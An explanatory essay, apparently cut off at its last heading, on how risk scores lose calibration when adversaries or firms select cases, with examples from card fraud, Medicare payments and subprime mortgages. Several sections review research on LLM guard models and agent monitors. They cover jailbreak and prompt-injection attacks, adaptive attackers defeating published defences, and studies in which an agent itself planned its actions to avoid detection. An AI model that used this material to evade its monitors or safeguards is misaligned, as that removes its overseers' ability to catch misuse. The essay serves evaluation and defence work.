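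The adjustment gives more weight to large groups, which suits a developer who wants to fix the biggest errors first. It suits an adversarial setting less well, because an intermediary can choose to send only payments from one small group. If that group makes up a thousandth of past payments, it has little influence on the measure unless its error is large.

### Staying calibrated against an opponent who picks every outcome

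Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration with no assumption about how features relate to outcomes. They treat forecasting as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a chance of rain, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether it rains.

If a forecaster never randomizes, an opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

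A forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated against the opponent. Suppose the forecasts are whole percentages, and the forecaster keeps a tally for each one of how many more rainy days followed it than it predicted. The tally at 0% can never be negative and the tally at 100% can never be positive. So unless some tally is exactly zero, there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 30% and 31%, with a positive tally at the lower and a negative tally at the higher. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other's tally. Rain would push the tally at 30% away from zero and the tally at 31% toward zero, and a dry day would do the reverse. The probabilities make the expected effects on the squared tallies almost cancel whatever the opponent does, so the tallies stay small compared with the number of days.

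Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe an opponent who sees everything except the forecaster's random draws. Even against this opponent, when forecasts only have to be right to within a fixed margin, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T days, and they prove that this rate is the best possible in general. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many days. For the stricter expected calibration error, Gopalan and Hu give a slower rate for Foster and Vohra's result, at which the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many days.

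The theorem shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

A payment company could use such a method to keep its scores calibrated during an attack, but perhaps only by raising the scores of honest and fraudulent payments together. Merchants who followed the scores would avoid some losses but would also turn away good customers. The method also needs each outcome before the next forecast, but disputes take weeks to arrive. If fraudsters could see the score before choosing a card, randomizing would no longer help, because they would already know the result of the draw.

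### Selection on information the model lacks

Multicalibration works well when an intermediary selects cases by delivery address, provided that the collection of groups includes the cases with those addresses and there is enough data. But like importance weighting, it needs P(Y = 1 | X) to stay fixed, so it fails when a thief sends only payments from stolen cards. The weight w then depends on Y as well as X, so no function of the features and the score can reproduce it.

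Adding the stolen cards to the collection as a group would not help, because the score would have to be close to 100% for every fraudulent payment, which again means perfect prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a similar demand in an example about two cities. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and the other a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days got a worse forecast than the other city's sunny days. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have identified those two days in advance, so it is unreasonable to expect accurate forecasts for them as a group. This answers the fairness complaint well, but it does not help against fraud, because a thief knows beforehand what the company learns only from a dispute.

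The decomposition of squared error shows how much such a person can still exploit. In the 2% band, the variance of the outcomes is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the grouping loss of 0.002025 is about a tenth of that. Multicalibration can remove that tenth. A model that sees only X cannot reduce the other nine tenths, but someone who knows which cards are stolen can.

Better features can reveal some of this hidden information. Suppose the company starts recording whether a device is new to the cardholder. Among the 9,000 safer payments, 500 come from new devices, and these include 36 of the 45 frauds. Those 500 payments now score 7.2%, above the merchant's break-even rate. The other 8,500 contain nine frauds and score about 0.1%. A thief with a new device can no longer get into the lowest band, and the company catches most of the fraud it used to miss there.

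The new score is also easier to invalidate. About nine added frauds would now double the error rate in the lowest band, compared with about 45 before. A thief who has taken over the cardholder's own phone can still send fraudulent payments that land in this band, and with enough such phones could fill it with fraud. Better features reduce the number of people who can do this, but calibration on past data cannot determine how many payments those people will send.

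Extra features also divide the history into smaller groups, which makes multicalibration harder to achieve and to check. If a combination of features has never occurred before, no re-weighting of old cases can represent it. And thieves may learn to manipulate the new features, for example by making a new device look like the cardholder's old one. That would change P(Y = 1 | X) again.

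## The case for testing against an active adversary

Few thieves may have used a cardholder's own phone so far, so past payments can't show how many of those frauds a model would pass. A security researcher would ask someone to play the thief and try to get fraudulent payments past the model. In computer security, a detector's error rate means little until someone who knows how the detector works has tried hard to get bad cases through. The tester sends only bad cases, so the result is a miss rate, the share of those cases that the model passes.

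### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The test that is easier to run uses a fixed set of past attacks. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 attacks that worked against earlier systems and finds that 20 of them pass the new detector, a miss rate of 2%. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the new detector, tries an attack, and uses the result to revise the next one.

The 2% is only a lower bound on the worst miss rate an attacker could cause, because an attacker can always send the same 1,000 cases. An attacker who learns which 20 got through can send only those, without inventing any new ones. If the detector treats repeated cases the same way, the miss rate is then 100%.

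Attackers can also select their victims. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) simulated fraud on customer accounts at a real online shop. The detector missed 24% of the frauds on randomly chosen accounts, but 38% on accounts that an outsider's model, built from other customers' data, had picked as poorly protected.

Fixed test sets also become easier over time, because developers can train on published attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten safety classifiers, recommends testing on adversarial requests held back from developers, since scores on public benchmarks may be inflated.

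Testing against an adaptive attacker can give a very different result from testing on old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against misuse of language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the defences change a model's instructions or training and don't produce a risk score, so not all of these success rates are detector miss rates. They still show that a defence can do well on old attacks and fail against new ones.

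Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, a principle that goes back to nineteenth-century cryptography. A test under this assumption measures how much protection the defence would still give if its design leaked.

### Calibration of safety classifiers under attack

Companies that run AI chatbots often use a second language model, called a guard model, to score requests and replies for harm. The score comes from the probabilities the guard model gives to verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled to add up to one.

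In 2024, guard models' risk scores were poorly calibrated even without an attacker. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public data sets. It calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from each model's confidence in its own verdict, so a 5% score for harm counts as 95% confidence that a request is safe. The best-calibrated model for requests, WildGuard, had an average ECE of 14.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

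The team also compared two sets of prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. One contained 239 plain requests, and the other contained prompts that attack methods had generated to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Six of the guard models can score requests:

| Guard model | ECE on plain requests | ECE on attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
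| Llama-Guard2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |

The average rose from 37% to 51%. WildGuard's calibration error grew more than fivefold, although it still classified most attack prompts correctly, with an F1 score of 92.8%. The two Aegis models did somewhat better on the attack prompts than on the plain ones.

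The attacks may not account for all of the increase, because Liu and colleagues did not pair each attack prompt with a plain version of the same request. WildGuard's error also ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across data sets of ordinary prompts, a slightly larger difference than the one between plain requests and attack prompts.

All 239 plain requests are harmful, so even a score perfectly calibrated for ordinary traffic could look badly miscalibrated on them. The miss rate does not depend on how many harmless cases the tester includes, which is one reason to prefer it in an adversarial test.

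Recalibration reduced the average error on the attack prompts only a little. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make it less confident, lowered the error from 50.8% to 49.1%. Correcting for the bias the model shows on a blank request lowered it to 43.9%.

Newer guard models are not always better calibrated on ordinary data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average errors between 8.8% and 25.8% on benchmarks where no one tries to adapt to the models. Llama Guard 4 had an error of 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3.

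### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved calibration by changing what the guard model learns to predict. The model uses the chatbot's word probabilities at the start of an answer to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be harmful. For the training data, the team had chatbots complete each answer 16 times from the same point, and a judge model labelled every completion. If the judge labelled four of the 16 harmful, the team trained ProbGuard to predict 25%.

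In one comparison, ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.5%, against 9.8% for the best of 13 alternatives. Across nine combinations of chatbot and data set, its average ECE was 72% lower than the best alternative's, although another method did slightly better on one combination.

These gains are less certain for low scores. Sixteen completions can't produce a target between 0 and 6.25%, so ProbGuard can learn a 2% risk only by averaging over many similar answers. In a separate test, the judge model labelled 5.8% of harmless answers as harmful. ProbGuard is calibrated to that judge, so if the judge errs at a similar rate elsewhere, a 2% score may not mean that 2% of the answers are harmful.

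ProbGuard also did well against six known attack methods, cutting their average success rate from 46% against an undefended chatbot to 0.75%. But nobody adapted the attacks to ProbGuard, so this was a fixed test. Huang and colleagues measured calibration on prompts from the data sets, not on the attack prompts, so their results don't show whether the scores stay calibrated under attack. The paper's main text also gives no false-alarm rate for ProbGuard (the share of harmless cases it blocks), which matters because a detector that blocked everything would have reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

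*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures calibration separately on attacks, because an overall calibration error neither shows which scores are wrong nor limits the damage they can do. It also cites research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over several months as attacks evolved.

### A monitoring benchmark with a budget for false alarms

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools such as email. Some of the harmful transcripts show decomposition attacks, in which a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The others show prompt injection attacks, in which the agent follows an outsider's instructions contained in text it reads while working, such as an email.

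The team tested 17 monitor setups, most of which rate suspicion from 1 to 10. These ratings are not probabilities, so the benchmark measures miss rates rather than calibration. Each setup may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts and is scored by the share of harmful ones it flags.

A budget of 10% is generous. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a monitor catches 95 of them. If it uses its whole budget, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, more than 1,000 for every harmful one it catches. A company that could review only 2% of harmless conversations would need a stricter threshold. The team tested three main setups on both kinds of attack using Google's Gemma 4. In five of the six combinations, no threshold met a 2% budget, because too many harmless transcripts already had the highest rating.

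One of the best setups within the 10% budget, a Gemma monitor that judged the agent's latest action in context, missed 5.7% of the decomposition attacks and 0.3% of the prompt injections. Another Gemma monitor, which judged the intent of the whole conversation, missed 4.4% of the decomposition attacks but was nearly useless against prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. The harmless transcripts in the prompt injection test also contained an outsider's instructions, which the agent ignored. This monitor gave 63% of those transcripts the highest rating, so it couldn't distinguish agents that followed the instructions from agents that ignored them.

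Flagging an attack is most useful before the harm is complete. Pramod and colleagues therefore also count how often the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's or outsider's goal. For decomposition attacks, the best Gemma setup's first flag fell in that window in only 49.5% of cases. It missed the window mostly because it flagged too early. The 49.5% figure is optimistic because the team picked the threshold on the same transcripts it used for the test. Choosing thresholds in advance lowered the Gemma results by about 12 percentage points on average.

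The false-alarm rate, like calibration, depends on which cases arrive. The team made harmless versions of the decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses at its first harmful step. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these harmless transcripts, at thresholds that kept false alarms on ordinary transcripts within 10%. A monitor could therefore exceed the 10% limit if many users made harmful requests that the agent refused.

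Pramod and colleagues warn that the benchmark probably overstates safety, because real adversaries can always be more creative than a fixed set of transcripts. They add that a good result suggests a monitor will catch unintentional misuse but gives no information about how well it will catch someone trying to get past it.

They also ran a small adaptive test in which a tester had five attempts per transcript but could not change what the agent had done. The tester got at most 5 of 40 attacks past a monitor that had previously caught them. Against the best monitor at its budgeted thresholds, the tester succeeded once in 80 transcripts. They contrast this with two other recent studies in which half or more of the attacks got through. In those studies, the agent itself was the adversary and could plan its actions to avoid detection. The monitors and tasks also differed, so the adversary's greater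 freedom may not explain the whole gap.

### Failed attacks and unlimited attackers

Adaptive testing can prove that a detector is weak but not that it is strong, because a failed attack shows only that this tester failed. If a tester makes 40 independent attempts and none succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the same tester's success rate is below about 7%. That figure does not apply to a more skilled tester, or to the same one after another month of work. Like a fixed test, an adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst miss rate, though usually a higher and more informative one.

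Differences in testing effort also make comparisons difficult. If one company hires two testers for a day and another hires twenty for a month, the second may report a higher miss rate even if its detector is better. Companies that want good results then have a reason to test less thoroughly.

Testing against an attacker with no limits doesn't solve this, because almost every useful detector would have a miss rate of 100%, and a merchant could not use that figure to choose between them. Someone with unlimited attempts will eventually find any harmful request that a guard model passes, and can then repeat it. In payments, a thief with enough stolen cards and phones can send frauds that look exactly like honest purchases.

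Nasr and colleagues accept part of this problem on purpose. They give their attackers large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. That is a reasonable way to refute a claim that a defence is robust, but a company deciding which payments to pass without review also needs to know how hard its defence is to break.

### Stating the attacker's effort

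A security researcher can reply that effort is measurable. Suppose testers with the same knowledge need ten attempts to get past one detector and 10,000 to get past another. An attacker with unlimited resources would beat both, but if each failed attempt costs a thief $10, the first success costs about $100 against the weaker detector and $100,000 against the stronger one. Even cryptographers usually call a system secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. Nasr and colleagues grant that some defences can legitimately rely on limits to an attacker's computing power, but they object to calling a defence secure when a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

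An evaluator can state these limits in an adversary model, which lists what the attacker can choose, what they know, how much they can spend and how often they can try. The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their budget, since a thief may see only whether a payment goes through, while an intermediary may see the score itself and learn more from each attempt.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states several of these limits for tests of AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and see its responses. The researchers also test an attacker who doesn't know the defence, and one who reuses attacks developed against another agent and doesn't query the target. Readers can decide which attacker resembles the ones a company is likely to face.

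Recording success after each attempt is more informative than recording only the total. In the small test by Pramod and colleagues, every success came within the first two of five attempts, so a sixth attempt would probably have made little difference. If the tester's success rate had still been rising at the fifth attempt, there would have been much less reason for confidence.

Effort is harder to measure when attackers share what they learn. Once instructions for getting free requests from Cursor were on GitHub, later users needed almost no skill or time to follow them. An evaluator should therefore measure the effort of finding the first working attack separately from the effort of repeating it. New tools can reduce both, so the evaluator should also date the results.

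Even a well-specified adaptive test does not show how many attacks to expect. Suppose testers with a stated budget get 10% of their fraudulent payments into the merchant's 2% band, which normally holds 200 frauds in 10,000 payments. If real fraudsters are equally successful and make 300 attempts, they add 30 frauds. The band's fraud rate rises only to 2.3%, and the merchant still makes money. If they make 3,000 attempts, they add 300 frauds and the rate reaches 4.9%, above the merchant's break-even point.

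## What selection within a score did to Medicare payments and subprime mortgage models

Medicare payments and subprime mortgages provide evidence, covering millions of people, of what firms do when their income depends on a risk score. Hired testers can show only what an attacker could do to a score. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, has paid private insurers according to a risk score for each patient since 2004. In the early 2000s, investors bought subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) based on credit scores and a few other reported features.

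### How Medicare pays insurers by risk score

Medicare patients can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The plan receives a fixed payment for each member and keeps whatever it does not spend. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when the government changed how it sets that payment.

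The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, fits a formula to the costs of patients in traditional Medicare. The formula gives each person a score, with an average of 1, and CMS multiplies the score by a local rate. The score predicts cost instead of the chance of a bad outcome, so calibration means that people with a score of 2 cost twice the average.

Before 2004, the formula relied mainly on age, sex and similar facts, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. Plans attracted unusually healthy people, and the government overpaid for them. In 2004, CMS began phasing in a formula with seventy groups of diagnoses, which explained 11%. Insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation, according to two reviews that Brown and colleagues cite, so they could still select people likely to cost less than the new formula predicted.

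A plan profits from patients who cost less than their scores predict, so it looks for patients whose scores are too high. In card fraud the selection runs the other way, because thieves look for transactions whose scores are too low.

### Patients who cost 5, 6 and 13

Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally common kinds of patient. A plan has to accept everyone who applies, but it can use advertising and extra benefits to attract the people it wants. This costs $1,000 a year for each healthy patient and $2,000 for each patient with a particular kind of cancer history, because the cheaper cancer patients are harder to reach than healthy people in general.

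| Patient | Cost of care | Payment before | Profit before | Payment after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded condition | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancer in treatment | 13 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

Before the change, the government pays the average of 8 for everyone, so plans seek healthy patients and the government overpays by 3 for each. The new formula adjusts for cancer but not its stage. The government now pays 5 for people without cancer and 9.5, the average of 6 and 13, for people with it. Plans then seek patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5 for each.

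If the same healthy people had stayed in the plans, the new formula would have cut the overpayment to zero. Plans responded by seeking different patients, but their profit still fell from 2 to 1.5 because they spent more on finding those patients.

A better formula can raise or lower overpayments, depending on how much costs vary within the cancer group. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12, plans still seek the cheaper kind, but the overpayment falls from 3 to 2.5.

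In the Medicare data, costs vary much more among people with high scores. A plan can make at most about $3,500 on someone with a score of 0.5, because costs cannot fall below zero. If it could avoid the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2, it would make more than $5,000 on each of the others, and more than $9,000 at a score of 5.

### Who joined private plans after 2003

Private plans did not report what their members cost, so Brown and colleagues looked at people's costs in traditional Medicare just before they joined a plan. They used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare patients a year, linked to medical claims. Between 1994 and 2006, it recorded about 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan and 73,000 cases of someone staying another year in traditional Medicare. The team calculated the score that the new formula would have given each person, including those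 in the years before the formula existed.

They then compared joiners with stayers, before and after the change, by fitting

cost = β × (joined after 2003) + γ × joined + λ × score + year effect.

Here γ is the cost difference before the change between joiners and stayers with the same score, and β is how much that difference moved afterwards. If plans began to select within scores, β should be negative.

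Before 2004, joiners cost $2,847 less than stayers, and their lower scores explained almost all of the gap. Among people with the same score, joiners cost $172 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. After 2003, joiners' scores rose by 0.106 relative to those of stayers. Each point of score predicted about $9,900 of costs, so the government could expect the new joiners to cost about $1,050 more. But their costs at a given score fell by $1,218, so the overall cost gap between joiners and stayers hardly changed.

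The $1,218 estimate has a standard error of $604, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost zero to about $2,400. Evidence from 8 million hospital records in twelve states supports the same conclusion. Patients in private plans had charges about $1,500 lower than other patients before 2004, and the gap narrowed by only $85 afterwards.

People might also join a plan after an unusually cheap year, which would make their earlier costs a poor guide to later ones. But that should have happened before 2004 too, when joiners cost about what their scores predicted. A more serious problem is that the government raised payment rates in the same years and introduced drug coverage in 2006, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the new formula from the effects of these changes.

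### Whether overpayments fell

Brown and colleagues estimated overpayments for everyone in private plans by using deaths as a proxy for costs. In traditional Medicare, whether a person dies during the year explains 15% of the variation in costs, more than the new score does.

Plan members were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare, both before and after the change. The old score accounted for roughly three quarters of that gap in the earlier period, while the new one accounted for less than 30% in the later period. Among people with the same payment score, the survival advantage of plan members grew by 0.613 percentage points. A death adds about $51,700 to a year's costs, so

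increase in overpayment = 0.00613 × $51,700 = $317 per member.

With the general increases in payment rates included, overpayments rose by $736 to $988 per member. In the 2011 draft of the paper, Brown and colleagues estimated that overpayments totaled $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8% of Medicare spending.

The $317 is weaker evidence of selection than the $1,218. In the later period, plans had recorded many of the diagnoses behind their members' scores, and extra diagnoses, like selection, would make members look healthy for their scores. The earlier comparison avoids this problem because its scores came from traditional Medicare claims. Brown and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no evidence of a net fall in overpayments.

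Raising the payment for every patient can also make selection less worthwhile. If the government adds 20% to every payment in the three-patient example, a plan earns 3.4 by attracting a patient in remission but 4.8 by accepting one patient of each kind without trying to attract any. Payment rates rose sharply after 2006. One study found about as much selection in 2007 and 2008 as before, and another found less.

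### How plans end up with cheaper patients

A plan can end up with cheaper members without rejecting anyone. In the survey, good health raised satisfaction with care more in private plans than in traditional Medicare. The sickest plan members were also the most likely to return to traditional Medicare. Plans may treat healthy members better, or sick people may dislike limits on which doctors they can see.

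Neither explanation accounts for why people who cost less than their scores predicted became more likely to join private plans after 2003. There is better evidence from the formula's grouping of breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer, so the formula tends to pay too much for women in the group and too little for men. After 2003, women in the group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

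Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split the ten largest disease groups by sex. After 2003, people were more likely to join a plan if the new formula overpaid for their group. This relationship did not exist before then, when the new formula's errors did not affect plans' income. Twenty groups are a small sample, but a general rise in payment rates would not easily produce this pattern.

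The formula includes both sex and diagnosis, so a multicalibrated score could correct these particular errors. But the formula omits ethnicity and income, and plans can use both to target advertising. Hispanic patients with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less than the new payment for them. Insurers also have records of their members' care that CMS lacked.

Refitting the formula can make the problem worse, because CMS fits it only to people who remain in traditional Medicare but uses it to set payments for people in private plans. Suppose all the cancer patients in remission leave for private plans. Those who stay cost 13 each, so an updated formula would correctly predict 13 for them but would also pay private plans 13 for each patient in remission, who costs 6. The overpayment for each would double from 3.5 to 7.

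### Selection and upcoding in 2026

Private plans now enrol more than half of eligible Medicare patients. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, estimates that the government will spend 14% more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. The difference is $76 billion, out of $615 billion in payments to plans.

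MedPAC attributes $57 billion of this, or 11%, to favourable selection, where people whose scores overpredict their costs join plans more often than others. Another $22 billion, or 4%, comes from plans recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people, which critics call upcoding and MedPAC calls by the neutral term "coding intensity". Without these two effects, payments to plans would be about $3 billion lower than spending in traditional Medicare.

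Selection changes who joins a plan, while upcoding, a form of manipulation, changes the score of someone who has already joined. Suppose a patient would cost $9,000 in traditional Medicare but has a score that predicts $10,000. A plan that enrols this patient gains $1,000 from selection. If the plan then records enough extra diagnoses to raise the score by 10%, the predicted cost becomes $11,000. CMS cuts all plans' scores by 5.9% to offset such coding, which leaves a payment of about $10,350, or $1,350 too much.

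Some plans submit false diagnoses, while others record real conditions more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare, whose pay mostly doesn't depend on diagnoses. Both practices make the score overpredict, because CMS fitted the formula to patients with less complete records. Coding also varies widely between insurers. In 2024, eight organisations coded more than 20% above the level of traditional Medicare, and 16% of members were in plans that coded too little to offset the standard cut.

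MedPAC's definition of favourable selection excludes any savings from the way plans manage care. It includes people's own reasons for joining, so the estimate does not show how much of the selection insurers cause on purpose. For example, someone who rarely visits a doctor may accept a limited choice of doctors in return for dental cover. MedPAC says that the available data often cannot separate the causes. The cause makes no difference to the calibration claim, because the score is too high for the people who join either way.

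A year earlier, MedPAC had projected that the government would overspend by 20% in 2025. Its estimate fell mainly because CMS finished phasing in a formula less open to upcoding, and because new data showed slower growth in plans' scores. Selection now accounts for most of the remaining overspending, which shows that a formula can become harder to manipulate and still be open to selection.

### Objections from insurers and figures from CMS

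Insurers' associations have paid for studies that dispute these estimates. Lieberman and Ginsburg describe and answer two of them in *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026). They are not neutral, since Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC and one of the industry reports also criticizes a study they helped write.

In that report, FTI Consulting objects that MedPAC estimates selection without using records of the care that plan members receive. Like Brown and colleagues, MedPAC relies instead on people who switched from traditional Medicare, and these people may differ from other members. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply that plans' records are too incomplete to compare with claims in traditional Medicare. That is a good reason not to rely on the records, but it does not show that switchers are typical.

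The other study, by the data company Inovalon, reached the opposite conclusion about selection. It matched 10,287 people who joined a plan at about 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare, and concluded that plans attract costlier patients and save Medicare money. MedPAC's method provides little direct evidence about people who join at 65, because they have no earlier claims in traditional Medicare. But this group is a minority of members, and another Inovalon study of people who joined when they first became eligible found even more favourable selection than MedPAC did.

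CMS officials estimated that upcoding would have added 1.5% to 2% to payments in 2022 if the current formula had been fully in force, compared with MedPAC's estimate of 4% for 2026. According to the article in Health Affairs Forefront, the two estimates are broadly consistent because MedPAC's includes four more years of growth in coding. Even if MedPAC's coding estimate were twice the true figure, the total would still be about $65 billion.

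Both figures come from a method that assumes plan members and patients in traditional Medicare are equally sick after adjusting for age, sex and a few other characteristics. If plan members really have more illnesses, the method counts some of those illnesses as upcoding.

Better data could settle much of this. If the same independent reviewers coded the medical records of random samples of patients from both programmes, researchers could distinguish extra coding from extra illness. Selection is harder to measure because nobody observes what plan members would have cost in traditional Medicare. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning some willing patients to one programme or the other. Complete records from the plans would reduce the uncertainty but would not separate selection from the effects of managed care.

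### Why mortgage lenders stopped screening borrowers

US mortgage lenders approved borrowers who were worse risks than their scores suggested, whereas Medicare insurers had selected patients who were better risks. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, attribute much of the mortgage problem to securitization, the sale of loans to investors in large pools. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

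Investors saw what Rajan and colleagues call hard information, such as a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home). A loan officer could also learn what they call soft information, which investors could not verify, for example that the borrower might soon lose their job or that an appraiser had overvalued the house.

Selling loans makes soft information less valuable to the lender. Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, and 20 of them would default. By spending $2,000 on each applicant, a loan officer can identify ten of the 20. Each default costs the owner of the loan $50,000. A lender that keeps all its loans therefore spends $200,000 to avoid $500,000 in losses. It makes 90 loans, and ten of them, or 11%, default.

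Now suppose the lender sells 70% of its loans and cannot choose which ones. Investors bear most of the losses, so screening saves the lender only $150,000, less than it costs. The lender stops screening and makes all 100 loans, 20% of which default. With these numbers, screening costs more than it saves the lender if the lender expects to sell more than 60% of its loans.

A model fitted while lenders were screening would predict a default rate of 11%, and would be right until the screening stopped. Every feature in the model would be the same afterwards, so importance weighting could not correct the error. The original default rate for people with a given credit score depended on lenders using hidden information to turn some of them away. Even if investors know that lenders have stopped screening and pay less for the loans, as they do in the theory, a model fitted to older loans still predicts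 too few defaults.

Lenders seem to have come to rely on hard information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially at low scores, where soft information should matter most. More accurate credit scores could partly explain the closer link with interest rates, but they would not by themselves make a default model predict too few defaults.

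### A default model fitted on loans from 1997 to 2000

To test the theory, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to about 267,000 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of such loans. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They then applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%.

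They also refitted the model for each year on all earlier loans, separately for borrowers with full and low documentation. Borrowers with full documentation had proved their income and assets, so a lender needed less soft information about them.

| Year of loan | Actual defaults | Predicted by 1997–2000 model | Shortfall after refitting, low documentation | Shortfall after refitting, full documentation |
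|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 20.1 points | 9.8 points |

The original model predicted too few defaults in every year, and by 2006 the actual rate was more than four times its prediction. Its predictions fell between 2001 and 2004 partly because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 639. The loans looked safer on the features investors could see, but loans with the same features had become more likely to default. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

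Refitting a single model for all borrowers reduced the average error from 14.7 to 8.3 percentage points for 2005 loans, and from 25.5 to 15.1 for 2006 loans. Even that is better than a real forecaster could have done, because the refitted model for 2006 used two-year outcomes for loans made in 2005, which nobody would know in full until the end of 2007.

Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test to check that their method finds no breakdown when lenders' incentives have hardly changed. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on loans from 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. The errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, against actual default rates of 11% and 12%, and neither differed significantly from zero. Ordinary ageing of the model therefore does not explain the later errors, although a test on two quiet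 years cannot rule out every other change in the economy.

The comparison between low- and full-documentation loans supports the theory from 2003 onwards. Both kinds were concentrated in much the same areas, so local changes in house prices and unemployment should have affected both, yet the error in 2006 was twice as large for low-documentation loans. In 2001 and 2002 the errors were about equal, which suggests that something other than lost screening, perhaps the 2001 recession, caused much of the error in those years.

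These figures come from the 2009 draft. The abstract of the published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reports the same systematic underprediction of defaults where soft information is most valuable. It also reports that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. This fits the theory, because a lender that has stopped collecting soft information can no longer charge more to borrowers whom that information would have shown to be risky.

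### How much falling house prices explain

The original model underpredicted the default rate on loans made up to 2004 by 4 to 8 percentage points. Falling house prices cannot be the reason, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. House prices are the most obvious rival explanation because a borrower who cannot pay is less likely to default if they can sell the home for more than they owe.

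For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in house prices in each state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans, leaving about 60% of the error, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans, leaving about 40%.

Those remaining errors do not measure lost screening. The model's estimate of how house prices affect defaults came mainly from a period of rising prices, and a fall that leaves borrowers owing more than their homes are worth could have a much larger effect. State averages also hide steep falls in particular towns. The errors on loans from 2003 and 2004 are smaller, but they are better evidence of a change in lending because falling prices do not complicate them.

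### Cheaper funding, riskier loans and false reports

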